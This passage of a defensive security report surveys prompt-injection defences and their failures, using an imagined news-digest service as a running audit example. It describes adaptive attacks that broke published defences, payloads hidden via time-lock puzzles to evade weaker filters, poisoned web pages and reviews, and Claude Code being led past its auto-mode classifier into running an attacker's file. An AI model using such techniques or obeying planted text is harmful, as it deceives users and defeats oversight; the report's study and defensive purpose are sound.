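Neither group tested its tool on recipes, but Geng and colleagues measured a similar problem on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks such as paying bills and answering messages. When there was no attack, the share of tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed fell from 82% to 71% with PISanitizer. In 11 of the 13 cases of harm that the researchers examined, the tool had deleted a legitimate instruction that the task depended on, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular account. PISanitizer did reduce the success rate of attacks from 48% to 3%.

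Ordinary news contains commands too. A flood report may quote an order to leave the valley before nightfall, and a crime report may end with an appeal to call the police. These are often the sentences readers most need. If SONAR follows its pseudocode, an attacker could also make it delete nearly the whole story by getting one command into the first paragraph and another into a comment at the end.

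Adjusting the threshold for commands wouldn't solve this. If the developer raised it until the recipe survived, a planted sentence would probably survive too, since one more command in a list of commands is not an outlier. Neither tool checks whether a command is meant for the cook, like the instruction to melt the butter, or for the software, like the request for rhyme. Some payloads, such as the note about page layout that worked on Comet, don't make clear whom they address. A language model could try to work this out from context, but it would have to read the payload, which would expose it to the same weakness as the paraphrasing model.

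To avoid publishing summaries of badly cut articles, the digest service's developer could log every deletion and send only the headline and link if the sanitiser removes more than a tenth of the sentences. This wouldn't catch the loss of a single safety instruction, so a person needs to compare summaries of how-to articles with the originals. The auditor should add clean recipes, police appeals and evacuation orders to the test set and check which facts go missing.

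### Cleaning only before a risky action

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that cleaning every text takes time and damages useful content even when there is no attack. The system does nothing until an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file, so it would leave the recipe alone. When an agent does propose such an action, the system estimates whether the user's request or some outside text is driving it.

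Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of the bridge story to a colleague, and the agent instead proposes to send the user's address book to a stranger. CausalArmor calculates how likely the proposed action is with the full context, without the user's request, and without each piece of outside text. The influence of a piece *X* on an action *Y*, given the context *C*, is

Δ<sub>*X*</sub>(*Y*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

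divided by the length of *Y* in tokens. If removing the article makes the action much less likely, while removing the user's request hardly matters, the article is driving the action. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, does these calculations, since many commercial models don't provide the probabilities.

By default, CausalArmor cleans any outside text that has more influence than the user's request. A language model removes the suspected instruction, and the program blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it. The agent then chooses again. The earlier reasoning may repeat the attacker's plan, and leaving it in raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

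In a test with a simulated shop, where the attacker could read the conversation and adapt the payload, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of its tasks with CausalArmor, compared with 74% without it, and took 38% longer. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker might split a payload across several texts so that none has much influence on its own, and they advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

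The digest service would get no protection from it, because a model without tools never proposes a privileged action.

### Passing on only the necessary fields

An agent that needs a colleague's email address may receive a whole contact record, including a comment field that contains a payload. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), a model states in advance which data it expects, in what format and within what limits. A model then extracts those data and discards the rest. A planted sentence doesn't fit the format of an email address.

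This resembles MITRE's pattern check for CWE identifiers, except that a language model does the checking and may make mistakes. It also can't detect a false value in the right format, so an attacker's email address could pass as the colleague's.

The method fails for summaries because summarising requires the whole article. The article doesn't have to follow a set format and has no redundant text to discard, so the payload passes through with everything else.

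For long texts, Yu and colleagues added a step called CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to use a tool. If the model doesn't, CheckTool passes the text on as safe. If it does, the program can reject the text or ask the model to delete the words that triggered the attempt.

Using both parts together, Yu and colleagues reduced the success rate of their strongest attack on AgentDojo from 30% to 0.1% with Qwen3 32B. But the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack fell from 84% to 45%. With gpt-oss-120b, the attack success rate fell from 26% to 0.5%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 62% to 48%. They found that the models sometimes mistook normal data for a trigger and removed information that the task needed.

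CheckTool might also cut steps out of a how-to article if a command in it resembled a tool the agent had. In the bridge story, it would leave the planted sentence in, because the request for rhyme doesn't require a tool.

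## Twelve defences tested by attackers who adapt

The developers of PISanitizer and SONAR attacked their own tools, and the attacks mostly failed. This is weak evidence that the tools are secure, because developers may stop after a few failed attacks, while outsiders have a reason to keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences as outsiders, using adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes with knowledge of the defence. More than 90% of these attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

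The fourteen researchers include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, as well as organisers of HackAPrompt, a contest in which people attack models. One of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product.

### Ten defences against injection, two against jailbreaks

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model. The best attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. These results are weak evidence about the digest service, where the attacker is a stranger who wants to change what the model writes for someone else.

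The other ten defences address prompt injection:

- Spotlighting marks the outside text, as described for Copilot. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text.
- StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model to ignore instructions in the part of its input that holds data.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are screening classifiers.
- Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the program treats the text as hostile.
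- MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent proposes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text is probably causing it.

None of these is a sanitiser model, so the results apply to PISanitizer and SONAR only by analogy.

### How the attackers worked

Every attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

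Gradient attacks use a model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. The researchers found them unreliable and used them only against RPO. For the reinforcement learning attacks, they trained a model to write attacks and rewarded it when its texts came closer to the goal. The model had 32 sessions per case, with five tries per session and feedback after each try.

In the search attack, a language model rewrote promising earlier attempts, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the best went into the next round, for up to 800 queries per case. When the defence was a classifier, the attacker also saw its confidence score. Few real services would reveal that score, but the researchers favoured the attacker because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

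Finally, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the agent work and then try again, but the organisers didn't tell them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

### The results on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks from the previous section. For comparison, they ran the benchmark's fixed attack, a template written to look like an important message from the user. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

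| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
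| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Meta SecAlign has no row because it is itself a model. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested. Data Sentinel stopped none of the new attacks, though its developers had reported that it missed almost none. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) separately describes attacks that used full access to the models and defeated StruQ and an earlier SecAlign in up to 70% of cases.

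With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack against MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the defence and 95% when the attacker had a description of it. The attacker had learned to write payloads that did nothing during MELON's second run. Geng and colleagues tried much the same trick against PISanitizer and it failed, though a stronger search might do better.

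Many of the successful texts looked like office procedure and presented the harmful step as something the agent had to do before finishing the user's task. Trail of Bits had used this approach on Comet. A classifier has trouble blocking such texts without also blocking real procedures. PIGuard resisted the attacks best among the classifiers, but an agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

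Together, the human contestants beat every challenge. In the 29 cases where a comparison was possible, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the best individual who attempted them all succeeded in 75%. The attacks were still not easy. On GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of the entries submitted against spotlighting worked.

### What the experiment leaves open

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75% of cases without spotlighting and 47% with it. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance in 80 cases, which suggests that spotlighting helped, although the researchers conclude that neither it nor prompt sandwiching adds robustness. They expect that a bigger attack budget would close the gap, and it might. In the human contest, spotlighting showed no such benefit for GPT-5 Mini, but that comparison covered only one task.

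The version of spotlighting the paper describes also uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues advise against, so the experiment provides no evidence about datamarking or encoding. Those should also be tested, because Microsoft's low attack success rates came from simple attacks on older models.

The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these results, because they were not all tested on the same benchmarks or against the same attacks. An attack counted as a success if the agent did what the attacker wanted, even if it failed to do what the user had asked. In real use, that failure might reveal the attack.

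The tests left out one important family of defences, in which the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text. A planted instruction then can't add an action, so most of the attacks would certainly have failed. The digest service already works this way, because its code determines every step and the model only writes the summary. However, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, 2025) point out that fixing the actions in advance does nothing against an attacker who only wants false statements or phishing links in a summary.

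### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

In the clearest example, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 0% of cases on GPT-5 Mini, both with each defence and with no defence. The test could no longer detect a difference between the defences, but a developer who relied on it would have concluded that any of them worked perfectly.

Like the marker test on the digest service, a test with a fixed list of payloads measures their average success rate, but an attacker will use whichever payload works best. Suppose 99 of the 100 payloads on a list never work and the last one works half the time. The measured success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who finds the last payload will succeed in 50% of attempts. The best payload may also be missing from the list.

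Damianakis and Psounis measured what the lists leave out. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injections into six classes by how the text gets the model to comply. They applied it to 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and to 4,000 entries from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by working defences. A template can belong to more than one class.

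| What the text does | Benchmark templates | Contest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gives or overrides an instruction | 99% | 99% |
| Imitates a trusted format, such as a system message | 35% | 76% |
| Disguises its wording, for example by encoding or translation | 5% | 69% |
| Gives a reason to comply, such as authority or urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Invents a role or situation for the model | 14% | 4% |
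| Dictates the form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

The agent benchmarks that developers commonly use to test defences, including AgentDojo, cover only two to four of the classes. None of these benchmarks contains a template that invents a role or situation. A defence could therefore score perfectly on AgentDojo without being tested against some kinds of attack.

The biggest gap is in disguised wording, which is rare in the benchmarks but common among people attacking a live defence. This gap is a good reason to add disguised payloads to a test set, but it doesn't show that disguises work better, because the sample includes failed entries. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in the contest data achieved their goal. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the classes are a working hypothesis, and a new kind of attack could require a seventh class.

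Covering all six classes would improve the digest service's test set, but the set would still be a fixed list. An auditor who wants an adaptive test can give an attacking model the service's code, its prompt and the summaries from failed attempts, and let the model rewrite the payload. The harmless marker word from the earlier test can still serve as the attack's goal. The auditor should report the share of articles on which the attack succeeded after one attempt, after ten and after a hundred.

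### A 1% success rate over a hundred attempts

The audit of the digest service showed that a payload that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance that a single try works and *n* is the number of tries. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% after 69 tries.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of strong injections. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) quotes the benchmark's results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions, which are based on the single-attempt rate.

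| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99% |

The formula overestimates because targets differ. Suppose that attacks on one service in ten succeed 10% of the time, and attacks on the other nine never succeed. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each service, the attacker has broken into only about 10% of them instead of 63%. An auditor who knows only the average can't tell which situation applies, or whether the digest service is one of the vulnerable ones.

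An attacker who studies each failure can choose a better payload next time. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells security products. When the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% on Claude Opus 4.6. Three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, so a model's single-prompt score is a poor guide to its multi-turn score. These attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to planted text, though, because an article gets only one turn and its author has to wait for the next summary to learn anything.

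### A filter that is weaker than the model

Better training data is not always enough to make a screening classifier reliable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models can decode hidden instructions that no filter using much less computation can detect.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time for everyone except the person who set it. The puzzle is to compute

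*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square *r* over and over, *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. The setter knows the primes, and can first shrink the exponent to *e* = 2<sup>*t*</sup> mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and then compute *r<sup>e</sup>* mod *n*.

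If *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, then *n* = 33. Squaring *r* five times modulo 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The setter instead computes 2<sup>5</sup> mod 20 = 12, then 2<sup>12</sup> mod 33, which is also 4. This shortcut saves very little work here, but an enormous amount when *t* is in the billions and the primes are hundreds of digits long.

The attacker encrypts an instruction with a key derived from the puzzle's answer. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like a string of random bits. A language model normally chooses at random among plausible next words, and the attacker uses this string to make those choices instead. The result reads like any other text from that model. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that can't perform the *t* squarings can't tell this text from harmless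 text.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and doesn't have access to the model's internals when it screens a text.
- Innocent texts vary enough for a message to hide in the choice of words.
- The target model carries out the decoding procedure.

The last assumption is the most artificial. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does this and admit that its behaviour may seem contrived. They don't show that any commercial model would solve such a puzzle while summarising the bridge story. They also don't show how often practical filters fail, so their theorem can't explain the failures Nasr and colleagues found, which involved ordinary readable sentences.

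Ball and colleagues extend the argument from filters that reject a text to filters that edit it, such as a sanitiser model. They show that the hidden message survives every kind of edit that a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a model's text) would survive. A filter that rewrote every sentence might still destroy the message, but it would risk changing the facts.

Their theorem about filters on a model's output applies only when harm is hard to recognise. A program can easily check whether a three-sentence summary contains a web address, so the theorem does not apply to the output checks proposed for the digest service.

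An attack on the chatbot Grok, reported in August 2026, applied a similar idea in practice by using encrypted instructions. Such an attack doesn't need a time-lock puzzle, because it only has to get past the filter in use. For example, Lasso's simple disguises got past Perplexity's detector in 36% of attempts.

### What a higher cost buys

A defence can be worth having even if attackers can break it. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited layer that stops unsophisticated attacks, and most of the payloads Google found on the open web were unsophisticated.

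A defence can also slow down a capable attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the cases where the search attack succeeded, it needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working text with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker with a private copy of the system can run the extra queries in a few minutes for very little money, but one who tests by posting comments under news stories could need 46 public comments and have to wait for the next morning's digest after each one, during which time a moderator may notice. The developer can add to this difficulty by keeping the exact prompt and filter secret and by logging every suspicious article. The attacker could still build an imitation of the service, since its code is short and anyone can rent the same model, but a payload that works on the imitation may fail on the original.

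Some developers have also begun testing their defences against adaptive attacks from the start. Kang and colleagues built IntentGuard, which has a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow. Ordinary code then looks for the source of each instruction and blanks out any that came from untrusted text. In a test with web pages, an adaptive attack succeeded 100% of the time on an undefended Qwen model and 8.5% of the time with IntentGuard. On gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 72.6% to 10.9%. As with PISanitizer and SONAR, the developers tested their own defence, but the high success rates on the undefended models show that the attack was strong.

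### How resistant current models are

The models themselves have improved. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that, in its tests of agent safety, the model improved most at resisting prompt injection. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the others come from the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

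| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The test is more convincing than an in-house one because an outside firm designed it, but Anthropic published these results when it launched the model that came first. The results also depend on the attacker. When Chen and colleagues let their system rewrite injections for up to 64 attempts, it succeeded on 31% of tasks with Sonnet 5, compared with 5.9% in this test.

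The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests. If these were a random sample of situations, as many as 2.3% of all situations could still be vulnerable. The result is also specific to Anthropic's own software, which may contain safeguards that a developer doesn't get by renting the model. With reasoning switched on, attacks on the previous model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

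OpenAI's published tests have moved from known attacks towards adaptive ones. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company considered the commonly used robustness tests saturated by July. By then it had also trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. The attacker and the defending models improve together during training.

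Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues nine months earlier, people had outperformed the automated search. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, where it cut one item's price to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

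OpenAI uses these attacks to train its new models, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One early technique, which imitated the model's own reasoning much as Ye and colleagues did, fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools Sol less than 10% of the time. Yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, which measures indirect injection, Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5. This suggests that resistance to one attacker carries over poorly to another. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't use it to check other models.

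Figures that OpenAI published in October 2026 for GPT-6 Sol also show a gap between direct and indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The model therefore failed against one in 10,000 injections typed by a user, but about one in 35 in text from outside, which is the kind the digest service reads.

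A new model can be better than its predecessor at resisting instructions from one source and worse at resisting them from another. Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly improved on web pages but got worse with pasted text. The digest service fetches web pages, but line 12 of its code pastes their text into a user's message, so the developer can't assume that the better result applies. Before the service changes models, the auditor should run the adaptive test with the page text pasted in the same way.

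## Articles that distort a summary without giving an instruction

A model that resisted every injection would still put a false story in the digest if a newspaper printed one. Suppose the newspaper reports that the bridge has collapsed, when the council has only closed it for repairs. The model writes three neutral sentences about the collapse, as the developer asked. An instruction filter doesn't catch the article because it contains no instruction. The filter also can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, since both can produce the same text.

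### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested whether one false web page could change chatbots' answers. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his website, which gets little traffic, he published an article ranking technology journalists by hot dog-eating skill. He put himself first and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that the article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

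Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Google's AI copied the page almost word for word, according to Gizmodo, while Anthropic's Claude did not treat the ranking as fact. Germain's method used no instructions to an AI system. The chatbots searched for information on the question, found his page and reported what was on it.

He chose a topic that hardly anyone searches for, hot-dog-eating journalists, so there was probably no other page to contradict his. The test shows that a chatbot may accept a single source when it has no other, but it doesn't show what a chatbot does when sources disagree.

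Germain said Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo repeated the question later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking and, when pressed, described Germain's title as fake. These answers don't prove that either company had fixed the problem, because by then the chatbots could find the BBC's story explaining the hoax. Germain had also published a made-up article about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. His interviewer at Scientific American searched for that topic after the BBC story came out, and Google's AI summary still presented the invented officers as real.

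Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, and failed. Germain thinks he kept it mainly because more pages mentioned him, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. If he is right, the article that debunked the hoax also helped sustain it. A program that compares sources by counting the pages that mention a claim could likewise count a debunking as support.

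### An invented brand in genuine reviews

Companies have more to gain from this than reporters do. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems will use it in their answers. In March 2026 Chinese state television exposed firms that planted fake reviews and within hours got AI assistants to recommend invented brands.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. They took 225 real products, from phones to restaurants, and saved ten search results for a shopping question about each. In each of the first three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one. They left the rest of each page unchanged, including its address and its place in the results, and added no instruction. Then they asked 12 models for recommendations and counted how often their answers included the invented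 brand.

With the original pages, it never appeared in 275 checks. With the three altered pages, it appeared in 13.3% of answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model, and 73.8% from the least resistant. The average was 42.7%. A single altered page was enough to fool the two weakest models 27% of the time if it came first in the results, but had little effect lower down. (The single-page test covered only six open models and only electronics and appliances.)

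The models were most resistant in markets covered by their training data. The average rate was 23% for phones and computers but 82% for restaurants. This is a problem for the digest service, because its articles report events too recent to be in any model's training data, such as whether a particular bridge is open that morning.

An attacker may need only to post a comment to distort a report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied programs that run many web searches and write a report with citations. They found that these programs often retrieve the same few pages for different questions on a topic, including Reddit threads that anyone can add to. To avoid posting anything false on the live web, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words of promotion to the excerpt from one such page. Across three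 open research systems, 38 to 51% of reports named the promoted product or business when the program received the altered excerpt. The rates were 22 to 37% across all runs, including those in which the program never received it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried filters that look for unnatural text, but these would have removed the wrong comments, because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum posts.

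### Buttons that do carry an instruction

Microsoft (2026) uses the name AI recommendation poisoning for a related technique that does rely on instructions. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Like the CoSnitch link, the button opens the reader's chatbot with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, so that the chatbot will favour it in later conversations.

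Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in emails, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The companies could use free tools to generate the buttons. These figures count attempts, not altered recommendations, because Microsoft gives no success rate and notes that some of the behaviour reported earlier no longer occurs.

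These prompts contain instructions that a sanitiser could remove. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for phrases such as "trusted source" and "in future conversations". That search would catch the published examples, though a company could reword them. But some of the prompts also contained full marketing copy, and in one the word "remember" introduced a description of the company's sales software. If a sanitiser removes that word, an ordinary advertisement remains, and a model may still repeat it.

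The table shows roughly how far removing instructions would get in each of these cases.

| Text | What a sanitiser could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Button link that asks the chatbot to trust a company | The request | The company's article and its claims |
| Button link that asks the chatbot to remember marketing copy | The request, and perhaps the copy | The same claims on the company's website |
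| Comment urging diners to choose an invented restaurant, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples | The comment, if the tool deletes every command | The same recommendation, if the attacker rewords it as an opinion |
| Germain's ranking | Nothing | The whole article |
| Genuine review with an invented brand name | Nothing | The whole review |

A tool strict enough to delete the restaurant comment would also delete the police appeals and recipe steps that SONAR endangers.

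### A security flaw or a bad source

One view is that false content without instructions is not prompt injection. For Damianakis and Psounis, an injection breaks the developer's rules or defeats the purpose of the user's request. A faithful summary of a false article breaks no rule and gives the user the summary they asked for, so on this view the newspaper is at fault.

Google's search rules fit this view. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that in May 2026 the company extended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results. Google may rank offending sites lower or remove them, because it chooses which pages its model reads. The digest service's developer has similar control on a smaller scale, and can choose feeds carefully and drop a newspaper that proves unreliable.

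Other researchers group the two problems together. A Google DeepMind paper on attacks against AI agents covers both hidden instructions and what it calls semantic manipulation, in which emotional or authoritative wording skews a model's conclusions, according to The Decoder. SecurityWeek reports that such attacks could promote products as well as steal data. Grouping the problems makes sense from a subscriber's side, because a summary that wrongly says a bridge has collapsed causes the same needless detour whether the article contained the false report or an instruction to write one.

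The distinction is also less clear once a model has tools. For an agent trying to fix an error, a false statement that a licence is needed can have the same effect as a command, as it did for the four models that paid in Zscaler's tests. As with injection, the remedy is to limit what the agent can do without approval.

For a summariser without tools, the scope of an audit includes how the program presents a claim, whether it checks the claim against other sources and how it stores it. An auditor shouldn't report every false article as a flaw in the program, because the auditor can't know which articles are false and the developer couldn't correct them.

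### Showing, comparing and storing sources

On line 18, the digest service already links each headline to its article. That is better than giving no source, but Germain says that people seldom click the links in AI answers. The developer should therefore print the newspaper's name beside each summary. The template can do this in ordinary code, without relying on the model to include the name.

The auditor should also check that each summary contains only claims from its article. In Luo and Chen's experiment, some models made the invented brands more convincing than the altered pages did. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented screen protector with praise that was not in the pages, such as a claim that it had survived drop tests. Checking the answer against its sources would catch the drop-test claim but not the invented brand, because the brand was in the sources.

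The program needs a second source to catch a false claim in an article. The developer could add articles from rival newspapers to the prompt, but the model might not compare them properly.

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial webs with thousands of articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They then put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several truthful articles were available and it was allowed unlimited searches. It averaged 6.61 tool calls per question, barely more than the 6.45 it made without the false article. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so it was possible to spot the contradiction. The human sample was small, though, and the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, were given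 no advice on weighing sources.

Such advice can backfire. Luo and Chen tried four defences against their invented brands:

| Defence | Effect on invented brands | Effect on genuine recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands and look for agreement between sources | Appeared more often, by 10.5 percentage points on average | Not reported |
| Keep only brands the model would name without searching | 95% removed | 68% lost |
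| Keep only brands that appear in at least four of the ten pages | 90% removed | 63% lost |
| Put professionally edited pages first and user-written pages last | Rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | None discarded |

They think the warning backfired because it made the models focus more on the unfamiliar brand. It may also have backfired because the three altered pages agreed with each other, so a model that checked whether the pages agreed would have found that they did.

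The four-page rule has a similar weakness. The attack used three pages, one fewer than the rule required, so an attacker who knew the rule could alter a fourth. The harm the rule does to genuine recommendations would be just as serious for news. If only the local paper covers the bridge, a rule that requires several sources would delete a true story. A false agency report that 40 papers reprint would pass, although it has only one origin. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a newer defence that pushes manipulated pages down the list and limits how the model uses any that remain. It explicitly aims to keep honest evidence.

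The digest service could compare articles and label stories instead of deleting them. Ordinary code can group articles on the same event and mark a summary "reported by one newspaper". It should count news agency copy as one source, however many papers print it. The auditor can test this with two saved articles that disagree about the bridge and a third that copies one of them. The email should show the disagreement and count two sources.

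A claim from a weak source can look like a fact when the software reuses a stored summary. If the planned weekly round-up gives the model only the stored summaries, the model receives "the bridge has collapsed" with no sign of who reported it. The round-up should include the newspaper's name and the date with every summary, and fetch each article again in case the newspaper has corrected it. An auditor can check for both in the code, then test the second by changing a saved article after the first summary and running the round-up.

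## When a web page summary can run commands

A false report about the bridge sends the digest's subscribers on a detour. The harm can be far worse if the model that reads the page can also run programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for software developers, can read and write files and run commands on the developer's computer. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi, asked it to summarise a website he had prepared, it ran his code. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports a success rate of 60 to 80% on a small sample.

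### A request for a summary

Claude Code can ask the user to approve commands one by one. In auto mode, a classifier checks them instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in this mode from 14 August 2026. Rehberger's figures all come from Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, so they don't show how often a user approving commands by hand would have stopped the attack.

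*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack from a site that posed as an archive of notebook records. The site's server returned an error to Claude's usual page-reading tool, so Claude tried a command-line tool and received a compressed folder. The folder held encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the unknown program, which was the safe choice, and instead wrote its own decoder in Python, as Rehberger had counted on it doing. Claude ran the decoder inside the unpacked folder, which Python searches before its own library, so Python loaded one of the attacker's files in place of a standard component.

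Running Python in isolated mode, which ignores the current folder, would have broken this chain. But the agent would have to use this mode every time, and many other programming tools also load files from the folder they run in.

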